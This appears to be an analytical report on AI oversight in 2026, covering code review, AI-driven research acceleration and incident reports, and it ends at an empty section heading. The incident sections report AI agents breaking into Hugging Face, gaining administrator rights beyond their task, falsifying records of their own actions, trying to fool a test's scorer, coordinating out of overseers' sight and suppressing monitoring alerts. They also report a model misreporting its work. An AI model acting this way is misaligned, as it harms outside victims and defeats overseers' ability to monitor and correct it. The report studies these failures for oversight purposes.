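By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company attributed about 90 per cent of these pull requests to AI, but the tools may not account for all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for company-wide changes, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. They found little sign that people had padded the count, since the typical pull request had become larger.

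The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The table converts the researchers' percentages into counts for every 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, on the assumption that the starting percentages apply to that period.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 times |
| With at least one human review | 890 | 2,110 | 2.4 times |
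| With a comment written by a human reviewer | 390 | 650 | 1.7 times |
| With no human review | 110 | 990 | 9 times |
| With an automated review | 190 | 2,600 | 14 times |

People were therefore reviewing more code, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew much faster. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those carefully.

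This was a single company that had chosen to invest heavily in AI. Review practices vary more across public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. A second person reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as before coding agents came into use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for requests with traces of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024 and later fell below 30 per cent. Oversight in these projects may therefore depend more on how many agents one person runs than on whether that person uses AI.

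*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared how people review pull requests by agents and by human programmers. Of 33,596 agent-written requests in popular public projects, 61 per cent had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments on the rest. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is probably lower than 61 per cent.

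### What a flat revert rate can mean

At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and the share that the company merged stayed close to its old level. If weaker review had let more bad code through, the company should have had to undo more changes.

The revert rate depends on more than the quality of the code, though. Let d be the share of proposed changes with a serious fault, c the share of those faults that reviewers catch, and n the share of the remaining faults that somebody later notices and reverts. The revert rate is then

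R = d × (1 − c) × n

Suppose that 10 per cent of changes are faulty, reviewers catch half of them, and people later revert 40 per cent of the faulty changes that get through. The revert rate is then 2 per cent. The next table shows two ways it could stay at 2 per cent even if reviewers catch only a fifth of the faulty changes.

| | Faulty when proposed | Caught in review | Later noticed and reverted | Revert rate | Faults left in the code |
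|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| AI writes better code | 6.25% | 20% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| People notice less | 10% | 20% | 25% | 2% | 6% |

In the last row, the share of changes that leave a fault in the code has doubled. If the company also makes three times as many changes, the number of these faults has risen sixfold, and the revert rate does not show this increase. People may well notice less, because programmers are less likely to recognise that code is working incorrectly if they have never read it.

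He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after an AI-written change. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while pull requests overall grew 1.8 times, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion. A company could learn more by having experts re-examine a random sample of merged changes, or by planting harmless faults and counting how many its reviewers find.

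Review also affects what later agents inherit. They read and extend the code that a company has merged, so a bad habit that passes review can reach their work. When one AI system writes a change and another approves it, no person decides whether the habit stays. The managers who set up this arrangement still control it, but they may not know what they are selecting for, like the breeders in Darwin's account of unconscious selection. The records from He and colleagues do not show whether bad habits spread this way. To find out, the company would have to check whether a specific forbidden shortcut, such as switching off a failing test, survives and recurs more often in code that only machines have reviewed.

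### AI's share of AI research

If people at an AI company check less of its code, an error they miss may affect the next model as well as the current product. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure. The same month, OpenAI reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security. Outsiders cannot check how the companies counted any of these figures.

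METR had an unusual chance to examine such claims when it spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated an overall speedup of about two times, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and said that people were using the models mainly as assistants.

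In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached its threshold of speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). That doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's October estimate, which covers later models and is uncertain enough to include speedups below a factor of two. Still, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

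Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Companies also influence some of METR's other publications. OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could edit METR's (2026) summary about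 Claude Opus 5.5.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. A large gain for individuals can also shrink considerably across a company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long. The unchanged part might include waiting for experiments to finish, choosing what to try next and checking results.

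Another METR test found more modest contributions from agents working alone. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record that people had already refined many times. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1 per cent improvement. Newer models may do better, and helping a researcher is easier than replacing one, so this result is compatible with a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

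### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A model that speeds up research helps its makers build the next model sooner, and that model may speed up research further. Rodriguez warns that each round would then leave less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor. Whether the rounds get shorter depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

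Suppose each generation of models makes research g times as fast, but the next generation needs h times as much research. The time between generations is then multiplied by h/g each time. If the first interval is 12 months and h is 1.5, a g of 1.2 gives intervals of 12, 15 and about 19 months. A g of 1.8 gives intervals of 12, 10 and about 8 months, and they continue to shrink. AI speeds up research in both cases, but the process sustains itself only in the second.

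METR's factor of two is therefore not enough to show that a self-sustaining loop has begun. It measures how fast Anthropic's models improved over a year, and h cannot be inferred from it. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that finding because its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation. It also warned that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check.

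Even in a self-sustaining loop, selection could remain under human control, because researchers could still decide which model to develop further and what to train it for. Most of the change between generations would count as transmission in the Price equation. The loop would matter for oversight because more capable models would arrive while people were still studying the previous ones.

### AI as a reviewer

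Companies can use the same technology to check work faster. In He and colleagues' study, automated reviews covered 84 per cent of pull requests, far more than people could have reviewed, and the measured signs of quality did not get worse.

Whether this improves oversight depends on how many faults the automated reviewer finds and whether people keep reviewing too. The next table applies He and colleagues' coverage figures to a good and a poor automated reviewer, assuming that a human reviewer catches 60 per cent of faults and that people and machines catch them independently.

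| Share of faults that the automated reviewer catches | Faults that slip through, before | Faults that slip through, after |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 24% |
| 20% | 45% | 49% |

A good automated reviewer would more than make up for the decline in human review, but a poor one would not. Either way, more faults would get through in total if the company made three times as many changes of the same quality. The calculation probably also underestimates how many faults would get through. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may miss the same faults, and people who approve more changes without comment may catch fewer than 60 per cent of faults.

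Developers still appear to do part of code review themselves. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on the requests they reviewed were valid. Between 13 and 23 per cent let AI generate comments on its own. The study's interviews suggest that developers often turn to AI review because they have too many requests to read, but the study found no support for the idea that AI review removes this problem.

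OpenAI's automated internal monitoring also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and METR praised the company for sharing the finding, The Decoder reports. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, because more serious problems would then probably come to light too. But it added that if later models misbehaved much less, it would worry that they had learned to evade detection. Fewer alerts could therefore mean less misbehaviour or less detection, and a flat revert rate is ambiguous in the same way.

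Checking an agent against a known rule is easier than deciding what to check for. In METR's November measurements, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Automated reviewers can therefore help a company look for known faults, but people still have to decide which new behaviors to test for.

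## Incident reports and how long people took to notice and respond

Incident reports can show when an AI agent did something its developers never wanted, when somebody noticed, and when somebody stopped it. Readers can calculate the oversight lag from these dates, but not from usage figures or review rates. The most detailed reports of 2026 are about the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

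### Seven incidents and their dates

OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates of the attack and the events around it. Anthropic's dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) and a later Anthropic post. The dates for September 20 come from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A dash marks a missing date.

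| Incident | First unwanted action | Detection | Disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents in training exchange notes on an unsanctioned message board | May 12 | About May 26, by one internal team | By August 26 | July 5–6, but agents built a new board on July 8; July 20 |
| OpenAI: access to a Medicare portal | June 18 | Known to OpenAI in August | Government told September 10 | — |
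| OpenAI: agents gain administrator rights over an internal software store | June 26 | First alert June 27; takeover recognised July 5 | By August 26 | July 5–6 |
| OpenAI: agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 | By Hugging Face, no later than July 13; by OpenAI, July 19–20 | By Hugging Face, July 16; by OpenAI, July 21 | Hugging Face cut access July 13; OpenAI stopped the test July 20 |
| OpenAI: agents take control of parts of its research systems | July 19 | July 19 | By August 26 | From July 20 |
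| Anthropic: models breach three organisations during evaluations | From April | — | July 30 | External cyber evaluations halted by August 31 |
| OpenAI: an agent in training consults an outside chatbot | September 20 | — | By September 25 | OpenAI stopped the training run |

Most of these incidents took place during training or testing, not in products customers were using. They also involve more than two companies. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions Cohere's claim that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

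How quickly people noticed and responded depended on who was watching. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they broke in, while OpenAI received its first relevant alert after eight days. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the access and at least ten more days to tell the government, and the total delay was 84 days. Late notice matters because a system's owner can often close it before the agents' developer has worked out what happened.

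### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, and it meant to keep every agent isolated from the internet and from other agents. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative, and did not intend to release. About 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

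OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board.

From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit did not give them access. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store. On the evening of July 8, one agent left a request for help where the others could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents, no more than about 6 per cent of those launched, had sent more than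 70,000 messages and files.

On July 10, an agent shared working Hugging Face logins on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got private data out of Hugging Face's servers, and another agent did the same and posted instructions. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for several hours, more than 90 per cent took part, and the total reached about 700. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

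OpenAI's staff did not stop the agents. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of them, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not learn which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and went public on July 16. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

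### What spread from agent to agent

The agents passed on logins, programs, research notes and ways of organising themselves. The agent that started the board had nearly used up its computing budget when a newcomer arrived with the same task and far more computing budget left. It sent the newcomer a file of its findings. The newcomer then became the board's leading organiser and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, and nine had received work that could be traced to the newcomer.

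Some ideas spread much better than others. On July 9, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, set up its own and asked others to reply there, and this time the idea caught on. The next day, another agent looked at a third agent's mailbox, noted the "new convention" in its reasoning and made one for itself.

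The agents also learned to falsify records of their own actions, which is more serious for oversight. At least three did so before the method became popular, but their versions barely spread. Then one agent published a version that others could run immediately, and by the end of July 9 at least 30 agents had used it successfully. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All were small, obvious tests, although a skilful forgery would be hard to find.

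These versions did roughly the same job, and the one that was easiest to copy became common. This looks like selection among techniques, with no person choosing which ones spread. But Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the earlier versions failed. One of the agents that had found a method stopped running 22 seconds later, probably because it had crashed its own computer, so its version may have disappeared through bad luck.

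### What the agents were trying to achieve

In the first public accounts, the agents were looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass, and OpenAI's August report also says they were trying to find the solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out answers that the scoring program would accept, but they expected it to also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find details of the program at Hugging Face so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI had no such transcript check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

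The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 appeared mainly interested in the scoring program and about 30 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and many mentioned both. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications closely. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for the analysis.

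Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The converts in Google DeepMind's swarm reasoned similarly, but many agents in that swarm complained or warned others. A search of the Hugging Face transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried. Unlike the agents in the swarm, OpenAI's had no obvious place to complain.

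### Inheritance beyond a single run

The first of the four questions set out earlier is whether a trait is heritable. If each agent had come up with the message board on its own, that would be optimisation within a task, however many agents used it.

There is strong evidence that the task itself encouraged the behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

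By chance, OpenAI came close to running the test for inheritance proposed earlier, which was to start agents without access to any old notes. On July 6, while repairing the damage from an earlier intrusion, it replaced the software store and erased every message in it. The first of the new agents in Wijk and colleagues' data started at about 21:00 the next day. Nineteen hours later, agents were exchanging messages again by a different method, without needing their predecessors' notes.

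But they may have inherited the habit through their weights. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board. It later reviewed the training records and found that agents had sometimes improvised ways to communicate and that training had reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were supposed to keep to themselves, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents in July more likely to think of a message board.

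Old files were a second route of inheritance. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. A later group of agents also found the July message board and adopted its system of signed messages. Heritability was therefore present, because both the weights and the files carried something from one run to another.

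This does not show that the behaviour spread by selection. Training adjusted one model's weights to favour actions that earned a reward, and every agent OpenAI later started on that model used the adjusted weights. The change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. OpenAI decided how many agents to start, and nothing in either report suggests that it started more because some of them had used the board.

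If anything, selection among the running agents worked against some of their habits. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, to gather information for the rest. An agent that volunteers stays in use for less time, so it has lower fitness than one that refuses. The willingness to volunteer remained common because new agents kept arriving with the same weights.

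Selection among models could have favoured cheating, because the scoring program did not check how an agent had found its answer. Suppose two models can each honestly solve 350 of the test's 898 tasks, and one of them also submits forbidden answers to the 198 tasks that no model has solved. The honest model scores 39 per cent and the other scores 61 per cent, so a company that kept the higher scorer would select the model that cheated. But OpenAI used the test to measure dangerous abilities, and there is no sign that it chose its models this way.

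OpenAI clearly did not want this behaviour, since the agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness and warned that they would fail otherwise. But OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and collaborative, and both traits contributed to the attack. If developers keep favouring persistent agents because they finish more work, they could unintentionally select for a tendency to look for forbidden ways to complete tasks.

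A developer could measure how much of the behaviour came from training by giving a pre-May copy of the model the same impossible tasks and an empty software store. Outsiders cannot run this experiment, because OpenAI has closed off access to the research model. Wijk and colleagues could not query it either, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. For now, the evidence on whether the behaviour was inherited through the weights comes from OpenAI itself.

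### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as an admission that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who investigated traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the store and made it unavailable. OpenAI discovered only then that agents had taken it over. The company shut down the store, withdrew the shared password and fixed the weakness the agents had used, then let the tests resume on July 7. The managers in charge of incidents still did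 not know about the message board.

Oversight failed at a different step each month. In May, people noticed the problem, but word did not reach anyone who could act on it. In June, responders noticed it but misjudged its importance. In July, OpenAI fixed the weakness in its software but did not change the agents' habits or their impossible tasks, and the fix lasted less than three days. OpenAI disabled 311 message areas on July 20, 69 days after the first message on May 12. Counting from the break-in on July 11 would give a lag of nine days.

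The attack grew from one agent's discovery to most of the board's activity in about half a day. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That would have been fast enough in July. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But a monitor will tend to do better on an incident the company already knows about than on a new one.

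OpenAI later reported, in October, that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A 30-minute target would be of no use in those cases because the alert would never arrive. California's attorney general pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in the lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

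The attack is also weaker evidence about deployed products than about research. In preliminary experiments afterward, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into its infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the instructions and software that customers receive. This is OpenAI's own result on a single test, but it suggests that how a company deploys a model can matter as much as the model's weights.

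### Pauses, a withdrawal and the return to work

OpenAI had shut down all work on the research model's family by July 23. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it found one more version still running and shut that down too. This was the most thorough correction of the year, because it covered the weights as well as the files. The leftover version shows how easily a company can miss an affected model even on its own systems.

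OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks, namely reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned training run on August 28. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers in early September, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report from Стандарт.

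The second pause came in late September, after the incident with the outside chatbot and the disclosure that agents had probed government websites. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had halted training of some of its most advanced models and said it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. It is less clear whether that training has restarted. OpenAI has since given selected customers access to a model called GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Vanguard USA, but it may have trained that model before the pause.

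Days after the second pause began, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model misreported more often than its predecessor what it had and had not done, and sometimes began tasks without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

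This is the clearest case of 2026 in which a developer found unwanted traits and stopped them before they reached the public. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and long tasks, so OpenAI gave up a commercial advantage by withholding it. In terms of the domestication debate, OpenAI acted like a breeder who rejects a productive animal because of its temper.

InfoCity reports, however, that the September pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, and that OpenAI plans to train Astra's base model further and build new GPT-6 models from it. Whether the dishonesty returns depends on where it came from. OpenAI can repeat the last stage of training with better rewards if that stage caused the dishonesty, but if it comes from the base model, later models may inherit the tendency and show it less openly. OpenAI has said it will study the causes, and comparing several models trained from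 the same base would help to show which stage is responsible.

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31. METR's figures for August to October show that the company's research accelerated in the meantime, so development as a whole did not pause.

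The pauses are good evidence that companies can still stop their own systems, but weaker evidence that oversight is fast enough, because OpenAI's pauses came after the harm or near miss that prompted them.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. No court has tested the allegations.

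TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to The Vanguard USA, Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The office claims that OpenAI has admitted to the number but has not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiries and answering subpoenas largely with material already public.

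Even if the figure is right, it is hard to interpret. An attack by 700 agents counts as one incident, and a single agent opening a forbidden website might too. Nobody has published how many test runs produced the 80 incidents. The rate would be one in 1,000 if there were 80,000 runs, but one in a million if there were 80 million. The figure also does not show whether incidents were becoming more common or whether later agents had inherited anything from earlier ones.

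Bonta's explanation of the attack differs from natural selection. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he calls it "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, and he dismisses stories of rogue AI as science fiction. On this view, managers knew the risks and deliberately accepted them under commercial pressure. That fits the warnings of May and June better than a habit that escaped everyone's notice, although the responders' misjudgement in June could also have been an honest mistake.

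### How disclosure distorts the record

The public sees an incident only if somebody detects it and then somebody discloses it. If N incidents occur, people detect a share d of them and disclose a share s of those, the number on record is

R = N × d × s

Suppose 100 incidents occur in each half of a year. In the first half, people detect 20 per cent of them and disclose half of those, so the record shows ten. In the second half, after a scandal, companies search harder, detect 80 per cent and disclose 80 per cent of those. The record then shows 64, and the increase comes entirely from more detection and disclosure.

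Something like this probably happened in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI re-examined millions of past runs with better methods and found behaviour it had missed. This search must account for some of the apparent surge in incidents after July. The surge may also be partly real, since more capable agents were running for longer, but a count of reports is not enough to distinguish a real increase from better detection. Such counts also make a company that looks carefully and publishes what it finds appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

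Disclosure also distorts the oversight lag, because reports leave out behaviours that nobody has found yet. If ten unwanted behaviours begin on the same day, people might find five after one day and the other five after 200 days. A researcher who collects reports after 100 days would see only the first five and calculate an average lag of one day. After 200 days, the average would be about 100 days. The average for 2026 is likely to rise as companies find older incidents, but it will not include incidents they never find.

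Victims partly correct for this because they have their own reasons to report incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But when an agent misleads its own developer or quietly edits a shared file, no outside victim exists to report it. The record therefore overrepresents break-ins relative to the subtle habits that selection could spread unnoticed.

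Companies also influence the independent accounts. OpenAI set the dates and questions for Wijk and colleagues' investigation and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers stand by their conclusions and report no important removals beyond those they marked. But they acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and what to leave out.

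Regular random samples would avoid much of the bias. If outside reviewers used the same method to examine 1,000 randomly chosen runs from each company every month, they could report a rate instead of a count. These samples would usually miss very rare behaviour, but they would show whether more common behaviour was spreading. The reviewers could also check whether the agents showing that behaviour shared a model, a prompt or a set of notes.

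## How fast testing and rules move compared with model releases

Outside reviewers need time as well as access, and companies keep releasing models while the reviewers work. Legislators take even longer. Public records give rough dates for releases, tests and laws, so readers can compare them.

### How often new models arrive

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for as long. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that by mid-2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median leading model had stayed on top for about seven weeks.

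The count of lead changes measures how often evaluators face a new most capable model. Customers may not have switched when the lead changed, and a narrow lead may partly reflect luck.

Anthropic's releases came at similar intervals. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 appeared less than three months after Opus 4.5, and that Mythos followed two months later. Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, on September 22.

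Companies have new models before they release them to the public. METR's November report described three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. The oldest had therefore gone unreleased for more than three months, and Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models in their research.

### How long evaluators have

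METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. That is more than half of the median lead on Epoch's index, but some newer tests would take up most of those four weeks. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, models rebuild real programs from scratch and can work for weeks at a time. An evaluator with four weeks might finish such a test once and have no time to rerun it if the result was surprising.

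Outside testers' access has become broader in some ways. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about risk. But METR published its findings on June 26, the day OpenAI announced the model, and could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, even when evaluators have enough time. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot judge from the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging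 Face attack supports its argument about timing. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

Companies can gain time by releasing a model in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first offered the model to a small group of partners at the US government's request and planned a general release in the following weeks. OpenAI later called this its most extensive evaluation period yet. Anthropic gave partners early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix security flaws. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI thinks AI was probably finding flaws at scale. This suggests that a restricted release can help people fix flaws sooner as well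 as delay harm.

Evaluators can also lose access to models for political reasons. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Britain's AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Politico's sources said the White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their September 22 models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

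### Reviews that arrive after the next model

Some outside reviews examine a company's own account of its risks. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Featured Research* dates the review to May 8, ten to fourteen weeks after the report. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey about how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

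METR's next review of the same subject, published on November 5, assessed the models that Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on July 15. In between, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and finished training at least two more models. The delay mattered because METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But METR had been working with Anthropic's data since August, so the company may have learned of METR's doubts well before the public did.

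### Tests that stop telling models apart

Evaluators also have to keep replacing their tests. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. At that point, the best models score so highly that the results no longer distinguish between them.

A saturated test can hide a large difference in reliability. Suppose one model fails 3 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent. On a test of 200 questions, the first will make about six mistakes and the second about two. Two equally reliable models, each failing 2 per cent of the time, would differ by at least four mistakes about one time in five, so the result would be weak evidence that the second model is better. Yet over a million tasks, the first model would fail about 30,000 times and the second about 10,000.

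Anthropic acknowledged in a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks, that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. When tests saturate, developers have to rely more on evidence such as staff surveys, which METR found unconvincing in the February report.

The supply of tests has not run out. Epoch AI began tracking nine more benchmarks in June 2026 and another 13 soon afterwards. By early July, the best model had scored only 56 per cent on MirrorCode, and models showed little sign of learning from experience in EBR-bench, which has them play a complex board game repeatedly, so both tests could still measure improvements. But tests of programming or board games provide little evidence about whether a model will hide a mistake from its user, and even a long list of new benchmarks may not test for that.

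### When legal duties take effect

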